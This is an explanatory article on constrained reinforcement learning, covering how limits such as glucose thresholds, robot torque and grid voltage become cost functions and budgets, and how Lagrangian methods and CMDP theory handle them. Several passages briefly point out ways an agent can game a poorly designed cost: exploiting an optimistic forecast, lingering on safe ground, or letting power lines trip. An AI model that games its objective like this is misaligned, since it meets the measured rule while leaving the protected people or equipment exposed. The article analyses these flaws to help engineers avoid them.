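# Encoding Numeric Safety Limits as Cost Constraints in Reinforcement Learning

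## Limits, costs and budgets

Constrained reinforcement learning methods train a program to do a task as well as it can while keeping some measured harm under a fixed amount. Engineers use them when a safety rule is a numeric limit, such as one on glucose level, motor torque or speed. Before training, somebody has to turn that limit into a cost and decide how much of the cost to tolerate, and this conversion can go wrong in many ways. Blood glucose in diabetes is a convenient example because doctors have already agreed on the numbers and researchers have built a training benchmark around them.

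### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts repeatedly in an environment, receives a score for what it does, and shifts towards behaviour that scores well, without being shown the right action. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built such an environment for diabetes, in which an agent recommends insulin doses and meals for a simulated patient who eats and wears a glucose sensor.

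One step lasts five simulated minutes. At each step the agent receives a description of the situation, the *state*. In this simulator the description is a list of fourteen numbers, among them the latest sensor reading, its slope, the insulin still active from earlier doses, the time of day and the time until the next meal. The list is long for a reason. The standard mathematical model of the problem is the *Markov decision process*, in which the current state and action alone determine the odds of what happens next. A glucose reading by itself does not do that: 110 mg/dL with a large dose of insulin still working is a very different situation from 110 mg/dL with none. (Even fourteen numbers fall short, since the agent cannot see how sensitive a given patient is to insulin.)

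The agent responds with an *action*, here an insulin dose and an amount of carbohydrate, either of which can be zero. The *policy* is the learned rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. Kwon and colleagues use a small neural network as the policy, and training adjusts its weights.

Each action receives a *reward*, a single number. In the diabetes simulator, the reward mostly measures how much the action lowers the patient's predicted risk over the next two hours, compared with doing nothing. An *episode* is a run of steps from start to reset. During training, an episode is one simulated day, or 288 steps, and each policy trains for five million steps, or about 17,000 days. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and training maximises the return rather than the reward for each separate step. The difference is large with insulin, because a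 dose that improves the next reading can cause dangerously low blood sugar two hours later.

Designers often reduce the weight of later rewards with a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, which multiplies the reward earned at step t by γ^t. This keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no last step, and it also makes distant consequences affect the agent's choices less. At γ = 0.99, a reward at the end of a 288-step day counts for under 6% of its undiscounted value.

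### Three numbers that share a name

The glucose rule comes from a panel of physicians, researchers and people with diabetes who met in February 2019 to agree on targets for continuous glucose monitors, the sensors that people wear on the body. Battelino, Danne and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical Targets for Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data Interpretation*, give these figures for most adults with type 1 or type 2 diabetes:

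| Glucose | Share of readings | Time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Below 54 mg/dL | under 1% | under 15 minutes |
| Below 70 mg/dL | under 4% | under 1 hour |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | over 70% | over 16 hours 48 minutes |
| Above 180 mg/dL | under 25% | under 6 hours |
| Above 250 mg/dL | under 5% | under 1 hour 12 minutes |

The panel wanted doctors to adapt the targets to the patient, and it published separate ones for pregnancy and for older or high-risk people. *Paradigm Shifts in Diabetes Management* (2026), a review of the American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards, reports that they still use the 4% and 1% figures for lows.

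In the second row, the **limit** is a glucose level of 70 mg/dL, which each reading either breaches or does not. The **cost** is what each breach adds to a running total. The panel counts time, so a five-minute reading of 69 adds as much as one of 45. The **budget** is the most that the total may reach, which is 4% of the day, or about 58 minutes. That equals eleven and a half of the day's 288 readings.

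The limit and the budget come from different kinds of reasoning. The limit, 70 mg/dL, is the threshold clinicians use for low blood sugar. The budget percentages partly reflect what treatment can achieve. Battelino and colleagues write that the targets for type 1 diabetes were informed by the ability of partly automated insulin pumps to reach them. Better pumps could therefore justify a smaller budget without changing the limit.

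Papers on reinforcement learning use these terms inconsistently. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, call the budget a "threshold" and gloss it as a "safety limit". Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call it the "safety threshold". Kwon and colleagues call it the "cost limit" and keep "threshold" for glucose levels. In their work, 54 mg/dL marks a severe low, 70 marks an ordinary one, 60 triggers emergency carbohydrates, and 80 serves as a safety margin in a run-time check. Their cost limit is 100, which could be mistaken for a glucose level but is not measured in mg/dL.

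The meaning of a budget of 100 depends on the cost function. In this benchmark, the cost grows with how far glucose is outside its limits, and lows and highs count toward the same total. By the formula, a steady 60 mg/dL has a cost of 0.525 per step. Without discounting, a budget of 100 would then last for 190 steps, or nearly sixteen hours, while the consensus allows less than one hour. A whole day at a steady 200 mg/dL has a total cost of about 40, well within the budget, although the consensus allows less than six hours above 180 mg/dL.

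The trained policies do far better than that. The reward also pushes glucose towards the safe range, the simulator refuses insulin doses below 70 mg/dL, and seven of the eight algorithms that Kwon and colleagues tested kept their training patients between 70 and 180 mg/dL more than 80% of the time. But a policy can stay within this budget and still miss the consensus targets by hours, so a doctor learns very little from hearing that the constraint was satisfied until somebody works out what the budget would permit.

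### The constrained Markov decision process

A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, is a Markov decision process with a cost function and a budget added. The task is to find the policy π that solves this problem:

> maximise J_R(π) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ]
>
> subject to J_C(π) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t C(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d

Here s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, and Σ_t sums over the steps of an episode. R is the reward function, C the cost function and γ the discount factor. E_π is the expectation, or average, over the possible episodes when the policy π chooses the actions. Episodes can vary because of chance in the starting state, the environment and the policy. J_R(π) is therefore the expected return and J_C(π) the expected total cost, while d is the budget. A complete specification also includes the set of states S, the set of actions A and the transition probabilities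 P, which give the probability of each next state. A task with several limits has a cost function and a budget for each one.

The glucose rule fits this form with very little forcing:

> R(s, a) = 1 if the reading is between 70 and 180 mg/dL, otherwise 0
>
> C(s, a) = 1 if the reading is below 70 mg/dL, otherwise 0
>
> 288 steps per episode, γ = 1, d = 0.04 × 288 = 11.52

The goal is to find the policy with the most time in range among all policies that spend on average no more than 4% of the day below 70 mg/dL. The 54 mg/dL row of the table would add a second cost function with a budget of 2.88. Using the constraint to limit time below range and the reward to increase time in range also matches the panel's priorities, since Battelino and colleagues want time below range brought down to its target before attention turns to the rest. The reward alone would not produce that order. Readings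 of 50 and 190 mg/dL both earn zero, so an agent without the constraint would treat them as equally bad, although the low one is more dangerous in the short run.

A policy that keeps every cost within its budget is *feasible*. The formulation assumes at least one feasible policy exists. If no pattern of doses would keep a particular patient under 4%, the problem as written has no solution, and the designer has to change the budget or the treatment.

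J_C can equal 4% even when one patient is far above that level. The panel recommends judging a patient on fourteen days of sensor data, so its 4% is an average over one person's days, and better days can offset a bad one. J_C averages over whatever episodes the simulator generates. If those include many patients, one who spends 12% of the day below 70 and two who spend none average exactly 4%.

Discounting distorts the budget differently, by counting early costs more than late ones. Kwon and colleagues and Kushwaha and colleagues define the CMDP with the same discount factor γ for reward and cost, while Wachi and colleagues give the cost a separate one. If a designer discounts the glucose cost at 0.99 and sets the budget at 4% of the largest discounted total that a day could produce, four low readings at the start of the episode (twenty minutes) would exceed the budget, but fifty-one at the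 end (more than four hours) would not. Setting γ = 1 counts every reading equally, as a rule about shares of a day requires.

Surveys trace the framework to Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Altman showed that linear programming can solve the problem exactly when the states and actions are few and the transition probabilities are known. The unknowns in the linear program are the frequencies of each state-action pair. He also proved that a finite CMDP with a feasible policy has an optimal policy that stays the same over time, though it may have to choose actions at random.

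Randomness can help when no single rule exactly meets the budget. Suppose only two dosing rules were available, a tight one that gives more time in range but leaves glucose below 70 for 6% of the day, and a loose one that leaves it there for 1%. The tight rule exceeds the 4% budget, and the loose rule leaves most of it unused. Using the tight rule on a random 60% of days and the loose rule on the rest gives an average of 0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 1% = 4%, with more time in range than the loose rule alone. No doctor would prescribe at random like this, but an expected-cost constraint allows it because it limits only the average.

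Realistic problems are too large for Altman's linear program. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually use a Lagrange multiplier instead, which is a weight on cost that they adjust during training.

Kushwaha and colleagues describe CMDPs as the prevalent formalism in safe reinforcement learning. Their examples include many numeric limits, such as maximum torque for robot arms, minimum distance between cars, altitude corridors for drones and dose caps in medicine. For many of these limits, a single breach can do the damage. An average handles such limits poorly, so they treat several of them as bounds on every step. Wachi and colleagues add the fine-tuning of language models, where the cost is a measure of harmful text and the underlying rule usually contains no number.

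### Between the rule and the training run

Wachi and colleagues divide the work into formulating the problem and then optimising a policy, and they observe that the past decade of research went mainly into new algorithms for the second job. The first is where a safety rule gets its meaning. Someone who starts from the consensus table and wants to train a policy has to decide:

- Which numbers become constraints and which go into the reward. Kwon and colleagues fold lows and highs into one cost, so an afternoon of slightly high glucose draws on the same budget as a short, deep low.
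- What to measure. A glucose sensor gives a noisy and delayed version of the level in the blood. A simulator can supply both, a real patient's monitor only the sensor reading.
- What a breach costs, and in particular whether a deep one costs more than a shallow one.
- How long a step and an episode last. With one-day episodes the tally starts again from zero every morning, so nothing in training corresponds to the panel's fourteen days.
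- Whether later costs count for less.
- Which patients and which days the average covers. Kwon and colleagues trained each policy on a single simulated patient.
- Whether an average is good enough, or whether every episode, or every step, has to comply.
- How large to make d, a number that means nothing until the designer has settled everything else.

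## Writing a limit as a cost function

A cost function has to assign a number to every glucose reading, and a limit of 70 mg/dL does not determine those numbers. The consensus targets are based on time, so each low reading has a cost of 1. Other choices are just as easy to program and can lead to quite different treatment, because an agent with a cost budget tolerates low-cost breaches to avoid high-cost ones.

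### Six shallow lows or two deep ones

For example, a patient might have six readings of 68 mg/dL on Monday, totaling half an hour just under the limit. On Tuesday, only two readings are low, totaling ten minutes, but both are 45 mg/dL. All other readings on both days are in range.

| Cost of a reading g below 70 | Monday: six at 68 | Tuesday: two at 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator: 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Excess: 70 − g | 12 | 50 |
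| Squared excess: (70 − g)² | 24 | 1,250 |

With the indicator, Monday's cost is three times Tuesday's. With the excess, meaning the distance past the limit, Tuesday's cost is about four times Monday's, and squaring the excess raises that ratio to about fifty. Tuesday is surely the more dangerous day, since both of its low readings are below 54 mg/dL, the threshold for a severe low.

An agent trained with the indicator can reduce its cost only by shortening the time the patient spends below 70. Once a low has begun, a further fall from 65 to 45 adds no cost, except that glucose may then take longer to recover. With the excess, the agent can also reduce its cost by keeping lows shallow. The excess also sets how depth trades off against duration, so one reading at 45 adds as much cost as twelve and a half readings at 68. Under the squared excess, it adds as much as 156 readings, or thirteen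 hours, so the agent would incur less cost by leaving the patient at 68 for half the day than by allowing a single five-minute reading of 45. Some doctors might accept that trade, but it results from the choice of exponent, not from a doctor's decision.

Costs that measure depth also depend on the unit. Many countries measure glucose in mmol/L, which gives numbers about 18 times smaller than mg/dL. In mmol/L, Tuesday's excess falls from 50 to 2.8 and its squared excess from 1,250 to 3.9, while the indicator total stays at 2. A budget copied from one system to the other would be wrong by a factor of about 18 for the excess, or 324 for the squared excess.

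The consensus panel accounts for how far glucose falls below the limit by adding a second indicator at 54 mg/dL, with its own smaller budget. Monday uses none of that budget and Tuesday uses 69% of it. Together, such indicators approximate the excess with a step function, and a doctor can read each step as an amount of time.

All three costs in the table are zero for any reading of 70 or more. If the excess could go negative, a reading of 200 would count as −130, and a day divided equally between 50 and 200 would look very safe, with an average excess of −55.

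Some limits apply to many parts at once, such as every motor in a robot or every line in a power network. The cost is then usually the number of parts in breach. Ten lines slightly over capacity incur ten times the cost of one line that is about to fail, so an agent trained on this cost mainly learns to reduce the number of breaches rather than their severity.

### Costs on a forecast

A patient whose glucose is 90 mg/dL and falling by 3 mg/dL a minute is less than seven minutes from the limit, yet all the costs above are still zero. A designer can make the cost rise earlier, for instance by setting each step's cost to the estimated probability that glucose will drop below 70 mg/dL within two hours. (Kwon and colleagues use a two-hour risk forecast in this way, but in the reward.) The agent then has an incentive to act before the breach, and the cost comes soon after the dose that caused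 it.

The budget becomes much harder to interpret, though. Two hours is 24 steps, so even with a perfect forecast, a single five-minute low would add 24 to the cost, one for each step that leads up to it. The forecast's errors also become part of the rule, so an agent can lower its cost by finding situations where the forecast is too optimistic.

The cost function often doesn't need to include a forecast, because many algorithms already learn to predict future costs. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023), a paper on walking robots, trains a neural network called a *cost value function* to estimate the discounted cost still to come from a given state. The algorithm uses those estimates to adjust the policy. An insulin dose that causes low blood glucose two hours later can therefore count against the policy, even though the cost function covers only the present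 reading. Its weight depends on the discount factor, γ. A cost 24 steps away keeps 79% of its weight at γ = 0.99 but only 8% at γ = 0.9.

### Budgets as rates

The indicator looks crude next to these alternatives, but its advantage is that people can say in advance how much of it they will accept. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, built on this advantage with a method meant to let video game designers directly specify how a computer-controlled character behaves.

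The usual approach is to subtract a penalty for each unwanted behaviour from the reward, so the designer has to guess the penalty weights. Roy and colleagues measured how hard this is. Their test character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. They trained a separate agent for every combination of seven values per weight, ranging from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward.

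With the marker requirement alone, the grid search took seven runs. All of them met the requirement, and many also did well at the task. Adding the lava requirement took 49 runs, of which two met both requirements and did well at the task. With all three requirements, none of the 343 runs succeeded. Seven values per weight make a coarse grid, and Roy and colleagues concede that expert knowledge or a better search could make good weights easier to find. An engineer would probably look for more good settings near the two that worked, but each new requirement still multiplies the size of the grid by seven.

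Their alternative is to make every cost an indicator. The expected total cost then has a simple form:

> J_C(π) = Z × P_π(breach), where Z = Σ_t γ^t

P_π(breach) is the probability that a step taken by the policy is a breach, with earlier steps weighted more heavily if there is discounting. Z is the largest total that an episode could reach. Dividing the constraint J_C(π) ≤ d by Z leaves

> P_π(breach) ≤ d / Z

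and the right-hand side is a rate between 0 and 1. Without discounting, Z is just the number of steps. The glucose budget of 11.52 divided by 288 readings gives back the panel's 4%. A game designer can write 0.01 for lava without knowing what an episode's costs usually add up to. With other cost functions, researchers had sometimes trained an unconstrained agent first, just to find a plausible budget.

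Rates also have the advantage of not depending on step length. If a glucose sensor reported every minute, the same half-hour low would produce thirty breaches instead of six, and the budget would have to grow from 11.52 to 57.6, while the rate would still be 4%.

Roy and colleagues then trained agents with budgets in place of penalty weights. They used the original three requirements plus two more, a speed limit that the agent could break in at most 1% of steps and a cap of 40% on time off the ground. With any one of the five requirements, the agents learned the task and kept to the stated rate. With all five, they met the requirements but failed the task completely, settling into a trivial routine. Roy and colleagues then added a sixth requirement, that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes, and the agents met all six and solved the task. The method also worked with four of the requirements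 in a much larger game world, where training took up to 50 million steps.

The comparison with the grid search is uneven, because each grid agent trained for three million steps, while the agents with five constraints each trained for ten million and also needed the extra constraint. But a designer could write down every number in the constrained version before training began.

Indicators also make it easy to require a behaviour instead of forbidding it, by using 1 − C as the cost. Using −C instead would turn the cost into a bonus, and an agent that collects a bonus at every step may put off finishing the episode.

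A rate can be misleading when episodes vary in length. If an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, the agent can lower its lava rate by lingering on safe ground, without spending less time in the lava. This isn't possible in the glucose case, because each day always has 288 readings.

A year later, Kim and colleagues used the same kind of constraint on physical legged robots, under the name *probabilistic constraints*. Roy's doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), includes the 2022 paper as a chapter but concludes that there is no universal solution to specifying behaviour and that each application needs its own choice of tools.

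### What discounting does to the number

Many algorithms use a discounted total, so the designer has to convert the rate back into a budget. Kim and colleagues use d = D / (1 − γ), where d is the budget and D is the rate. If a designer will tolerate 25 breaches in 1,000 steps, the rate is 0.025 and the budget at γ = 0.99 is 2.5. Entering 25 instead would allow about 250 breaches in 1,000 steps, and the constraint would still appear satisfied in the training log.

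| γ | Steps per episode | Largest possible total, Z | Budget for a rate of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 25 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 288 | 94.5 | 2.36 |
| 0.995 | 48 | 42.8 | 1.07 |

The formula D / (1 − γ) assumes very long episodes. For the 48-step episodes in the last row, it gives a budget of 5, which would allow breaches in nearly 12% of steps.

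Even the correct budget matches the intended breach rate only if breaches are spread evenly through the episode, because early breaches count for more than late ones.

Roy and colleagues avoid the conversion. They compare the stated rate with an unweighted average of the indicator over a batch of recent steps (2,000 in the smaller game). They apply discounting only in the networks that estimate future costs. The budget therefore still refers to an ordinary share of steps, although the policy learns from estimates that give distant breaches less weight.

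### Motor limits on walking robots

Kim and colleagues trained controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot. Three of their constraints limit the angle, speed and torque of the joints, and the program can read the permitted ranges from a file that describes the robot. The cost for each of these constraints is the fraction of joints outside their permitted range, and its budget is a rate of 0.025.

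This is looser than a limit on how often any motor may exceed its rating. In a robot with twelve joints, one motor over its torque limit adds only 1/12 to the cost of a step. If the other eleven always stayed within their limits, that motor could exceed its own in 30% of steps and the robot would exactly meet the budget.

The trained robots stayed far below this. In about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, the four-legged robot Raibo had an average torque cost of 0.002. Even if one joint accounted for all of that cost, it would have exceeded its limit 2.4% of the time, or for about 36 seconds. Whether that is harmless depends on the motor and on whether the 36 seconds were consecutive, and the average cost gives no information about either.

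For other quantities, Kim and colleagues used the physical value itself as the cost, rather than an indicator or an excess. One such cost is the speed at which a foot slides while touching the ground. The budget is the same number as the limit, an average of 0.2 m/s for the four-legged robots. Because the constraint applies to the average, slow steps can make up for fast ones. This would protect a motor or a patient poorly, but it is reasonable for sliding feet, since some slipping is unavoidable on slippery ground and the aim is to keep it low overall. For a minimum, they reversed the sign, so a rule that the feet should rise at least 7 cm on average becomes a cost of minus the height, with a budget of −0.07 m.

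Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion*, worked with Bolt, a small two-legged robot with no arms or flat feet. They write the constraints on torque, joint velocity, joint acceleration and foot force as the value minus its limit. For collisions of the knee or body with the ground, they use an indicator, which is 1 if there is a collision and 0 otherwise.

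Going by the list of costs alone, one would expect a breach of 5 newton-metres to be worse than a breach of 1. The constraint is

> P(c_i > 0) ≤ ε_i

where c_i is the cost and ε_i the permitted rate. Only the sign of the cost matters here, so the constraint treats the two breaches alike. (Their training method, which uses constraints as conditions for ending an episode, is a separate matter from what the constraint permits.) Roux and colleagues also give each of Bolt's six motors its own torque cost, so idle motors cannot offset a busy one as they can in the shared cost that Kim and colleagues use.

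### Voltage and line limits in power networks

Electricity networks have limits at hundreds of places at once, which makes counting violations an attractive way to define the cost. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated power-system tasks, requires the voltage at every *bus*, or connection point, to stay between 0.94 and 1.06 times its nominal value. The cost is the number of buses outside this band. A bus at 0.941 adds nothing to the cost, while buses at 0.939 and 0.80 each add 1.

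One task is to shift and cut flexible demand on a 33-bus local network, in 48 half-hour steps a day. With no control, the network averaged 0.207 voltage breaches per step, or about ten a day. PPO, a standard algorithm trained here only to reduce energy losses, cut this to about one breach every two months. A version of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier on the voltage cost did worse, at nearly one a day. Pan and colleagues observe that as breaches became rare, the cost signal that adjusts the multiplier became sparse. In a well-run network, a count of breaches is almost always zero, even as voltages drift towards the edge of the allowed band.

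The benchmark treats overloaded power lines differently from task to task. In a task with batteries, solar panels and flexible loads, the cost is the number of lines above capacity. In the task of running a 118-bus transmission grid, it is the total overload in megawatts. The transmission results include both measures, so they show how much the choice matters:

| Transmission task | PPO | PPO with Lagrange multiplier |
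|---|---|---|
| Share of steps with an overload | 35.5% | 5.9% |
| Total overload cost per day | 247.67 | 1.76 |
| Operating cost per day | £1.58 million | £3.50 million |

The constraint made overloads six times rarer by the first measure and cut them about 140-fold by the second. The average excess in an overloaded half-hour fell from about 14.5 MW to about 0.6 MW. This is expected when training on the excess, because removing a large overload lowers the cost much more than removing a small one. An operator that never allows a line to exceed its rating would still have a breach in one half-hour out of seventeen.

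The same benchmark encodes other limits differently. In a data centre, the cost of overheating is the amount by which the temperature exceeds the maximum. For batteries, the penalty is the square of the gap between the final charge and a target. With charge on a scale from 0 to 1, missing the target by 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.01, and missing it by 0.5 gives 0.25. Small misses therefore add little, which seems sensible because being slightly off a target does little harm.

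*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark designed with grid operators, defines cost as the number of overloaded lines plus the number that the simulator has disconnected for protection, so a disconnected line continues to add to the cost. The simulator disconnects a line that stays overloaded for more than two steps, to prevent damage. A disconnected line carries no power and cannot be overloaded, so an agent could reduce a plain count of overloads by letting lines trip.

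Marchesini and colleagues use two indicator costs and a budget of zero for failures that no operator would accept: unmet demand and a grid that splits into separate parts. An episode ends when either failure occurs, so its total cost can only be 0, 1 or 2, however many customers lose power. The average cost over many episodes is then close to the share of episodes that end in failure.

Marchesini and colleagues tested a Lagrangian version of PPO with each of these constraints on their smallest grid, which has 14 substations. It ran the grid poorly and often exceeded the budgets. The constrained agents also had worse overloads than the unconstrained ones. They suggest that the constraints may have made it difficult to learn the task at all.

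## Training under a budget with a Lagrange multiplier

The constrained agents in both power-grid benchmarks were trained with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight on cost that rises while the policy exceeds its budget and falls while the policy stays within it. The method is popular because it turns a constrained problem into ordinary reinforcement learning with a changing reward, for which good software already exists. But it often meets the budget only on average over many successive versions of the policy, so the one version chosen for use may exceed it.

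### A price on cost

The *Lagrangian* combines return, cost and budget in one expression:

> L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

A policy that is 3 units over budget loses 3λ, and one that is 3 units under gains 3λ. The constrained problem is then the same as

> max over π of [ min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ) ]

To see why, suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to minimize L. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ. If the policy is within budget, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves only the return. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest return among those within budget.

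Algorithms usually solve the problem in the opposite order, fixing λ first:

> min over λ ≥ 0 of [ max over π of L(π, λ) ]

This is convenient because, for a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant and the rest is the return for a modified reward:

> r_λ(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ C(s, a)

Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise that. The maximum, as a function of λ, is the *dual function* g(λ). It is never lower than the best feasible return, since a feasible policy has J_C(π) − d ≤ 0 and so L is at least J_R. Minimising g therefore means looking for the tightest of these upper bounds. The function is convex, so it has no false minima, and it has only one variable per constraint. The slope of g is d − J_C(π), where π is the best policy for the current λ, so a step downhill is

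> λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d))

with η as the step size. Textbooks that minimise a loss instead of maximising a return have the signs reversed, hence the usual name for this procedure, *dual ascent*.

Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as the "price" of violating the constraint. More exactly, at the solution it is the extra return that one more unit of budget would allow. For example, the two dosing rules leave glucose below 70 mg/dL for 6% and 1% of the day. Suppose they keep it in range for 80% and 70% of the day. Switching from the 1% rule to the 6% rule then raises time in range by ten points and time below 70 by five, so λ is 2. Allowing one more low reading a day would give two more readings in range. A doctor can judge from that exchange whether the budget seems too strict or too generous, which is hard to do from the budget alone. If the best policy doesn't use the whole budget,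 the constraint is not *binding*, and λ is zero.

### When the two orders agree

Fixing λ first can give a higher value than the original problem. The difference is the *duality gap*. If there is a gap, the best λ may lead to a policy that does not solve the original problem. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that there is no gap if the rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly under every budget (*Slater's condition*). This holds even though reinforcement learning problems are not convex, and nonconvex problems often have a gap.

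The proof works by mixing policies. Any policy visits each combination of state and action with some frequency, and J_R and J_C are both weighted sums of those frequencies. For any two policies, some third policy has exactly the average of their frequencies, so it also has the average of their returns and costs. The best achievable return at a budget halfway between two others is therefore at least the average of the best returns at those two budgets. This makes the best return a concave function of the budget, which together with Slater's condition rules out a duality gap.

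Slater's condition fails when costs are never negative and the budget is zero, because no policy can be strictly under budget. The theorem then does not apply. The dual update also can never lower λ, because J_C(π) is never below the budget. Marchesini and colleagues set budgets of zero for power cuts and split grids, which may partly explain why their constrained agents learned so little.

The theorem covers all possible policies, and a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues also bound what this costs. If the network can imitate every policy to within an error ε, the loss is at most

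> (B_R + λ B_C) × ε / (1 − γ)

where B_R and B_C are the largest possible reward and cost per step, and λ is the multiplier for a slightly stricter version of the problem. At γ = 0.99 the last factor is 100ε, so the network has to be a very good imitator before the bound says much.

Paternain and colleagues acknowledge two further problems. Their convergence result assumes that the learning algorithm gets close to the best policy for every λ, which nobody can check for a large network. And the usual policy network outputs the mean, and sometimes the spread, of a single bell curve over actions, so it can't represent a random choice between braking hard and not braking at all. They tested the method on a much easier problem, a small grid world where the agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap vanished when they used an exact solver for each λ. It shrank more slowly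 when they took one ordinary learning step per λ, but the agent still learned to take the safe bridge.

### A case small enough to do by hand

Even when the duality gap is zero, solving the dual problem does not by itself give a policy. Suppose an agent has only two actions: "fast", which earns 1 and costs 1, and "slow", which earns 0.4 and costs 0. If the budget is 0.1 per step, the best policy is to choose "fast" with probability 0.1 at each step, which earns an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46 per step.

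The dual function is

> g(λ) = max(1 − λ, 0.4) + 0.1λ

and its lowest value is 0.46, at λ = 0.6. The gap is zero, as the theorem promises. But at λ = 0.6 both actions score exactly 0.4, so every policy is equally good, including one that always goes fast and spends ten times the budget. The right price leaves the agent indifferent, and a designer who fixed λ there in advance would have no way to predict what the agent would do.

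Dual ascent starts from λ = 0 with η = 0.5. At each update the agent adopts the best policy for the current λ, choosing slow when policies tie. Going fast raises λ by 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.45, and going slow lowers it by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

| Update | λ before | Score for fast | Score for slow | Policy | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | always fast | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.40 | always fast | 0.90 |
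| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.40 | always slow | 0.85 |
| 4 to 9 | 0.85 down to 0.60 | 0.15 to 0.40 | 0.40 | always slow | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 | always fast | 1.00 |
| 11 to 19 | 1.00 down to 0.60 | 0.00 to 0.40 | 0.40 | always slow | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 | always fast | 1.00 |

From here, λ repeats a ten-update cycle in which it drops just below 0.6, jumps to 1.00 and drifts down again. The agent goes fast in one update out of ten, so the average return is 0.46 and the average cost approaches 0.1, but none of the individual policies uses exactly the budget. An engineer who stops training and keeps the current policy has a 90% chance of getting one that never uses the budget and a 10% chance of getting one that exceeds it tenfold.

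The average comes out right almost by bookkeeping. λ is a running total of every excess so far, so over T updates that start from λ = 0

> average cost ≤ d + λ_T / (ηT)

and the last term shrinks towards zero as long as λ stays bounded. In this example the average cost is 0.20 after 20 updates, 0.12 after 100 and 0.102 after 1,000.

A smaller step size narrows the swings in λ but not those in the policy. With η = 0.05, λ eventually moves between 0.595 and 0.64, but the agent still alternates between always fast and always slow. The agent also goes fast fourteen times in a row at the start, instead of twice.

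Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues proved the general version of this in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). While the dual updates keep running, the long-run behaviour meets the constraints with probability one, and its average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest gap between a step's cost and the budget. Here that bound is 0.2, which is very loose because the actual shortfall disappears. There is no similar guarantee for the policy at any single update. Their example is a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible between them. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the task perfectly, but no fixed weighting of the rewards reliably produces that policy.

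Their remedy is to keep updating λ after training has finished. The policy network receives λ as an extra input and learns the right behaviour for every value, so it can adapt as λ rises after breaches and falls in periods without them. An insulin controller built like this would become more cautious after a run of low glucose readings and relax again later. That seems a reasonable way to meet a target for time below range. It would not protect a motor that one overload can burn out, because λ rises only after the overload.

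### PPO-Lagrangian, step by step

Practical algorithms alternate between small changes to the policy and small changes to λ, rather than solving for the best policy at every λ. The most common version adds a multiplier to PPO. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes one round of this version roughly as follows.

1. **Collect episodes.** The current policy acts for a batch of steps, and the program records the reward and the cost of each step.
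2. **Estimate advantages.** An *advantage* measures how much better an action turned out than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. One network predicts future reward and another predicts future cost, which gives each action a reward advantage A_R and a cost advantage A_C. A positive A_C means more cost than usual.
3. **Update the policy.** The program combines the two as (A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ) and adjusts the policy to make actions with a positive total more likely. PPO's *clipping* removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one round.
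4. **Update λ.** The program compares the average cost of the recorded episodes with the budget and applies the dual update.

Suppose a large insulin dose has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1. At λ = 1, its combined advantage is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5, so the policy learns to give such doses more often. At λ = 3, the combined advantage is (2 − 3) / 4 = −0.25, so the policy learns to give them less often.

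Earlier programs used a single network to predict the combined reward, but its predictions become outdated whenever λ changes. Separate networks for reward and cost avoid this problem. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the size of policy updates steady, since a large λ would otherwise cause large changes to the network.

Step 4 updates λ using only the costs in the latest batch. Each batch without any cost lowers λ by ηd, whether the policy is comfortably safe or was just lucky. This fits what Pan and colleagues saw in their local voltage network, where breaches became so rare that there was little cost data for updating the multiplier.

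### Safety Gym and constrained policy optimisation

Before 2019, researchers had trained constrained agents on many different tasks, so it was hard to tell which methods were better. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. The robots range from a simple sliding point to Doggo, a four-legged robot with twelve joints. In a typical task, the robot has to reach a goal, and each time it does, a new goal appears somewhere else. The episode ends at 1,000 steps.

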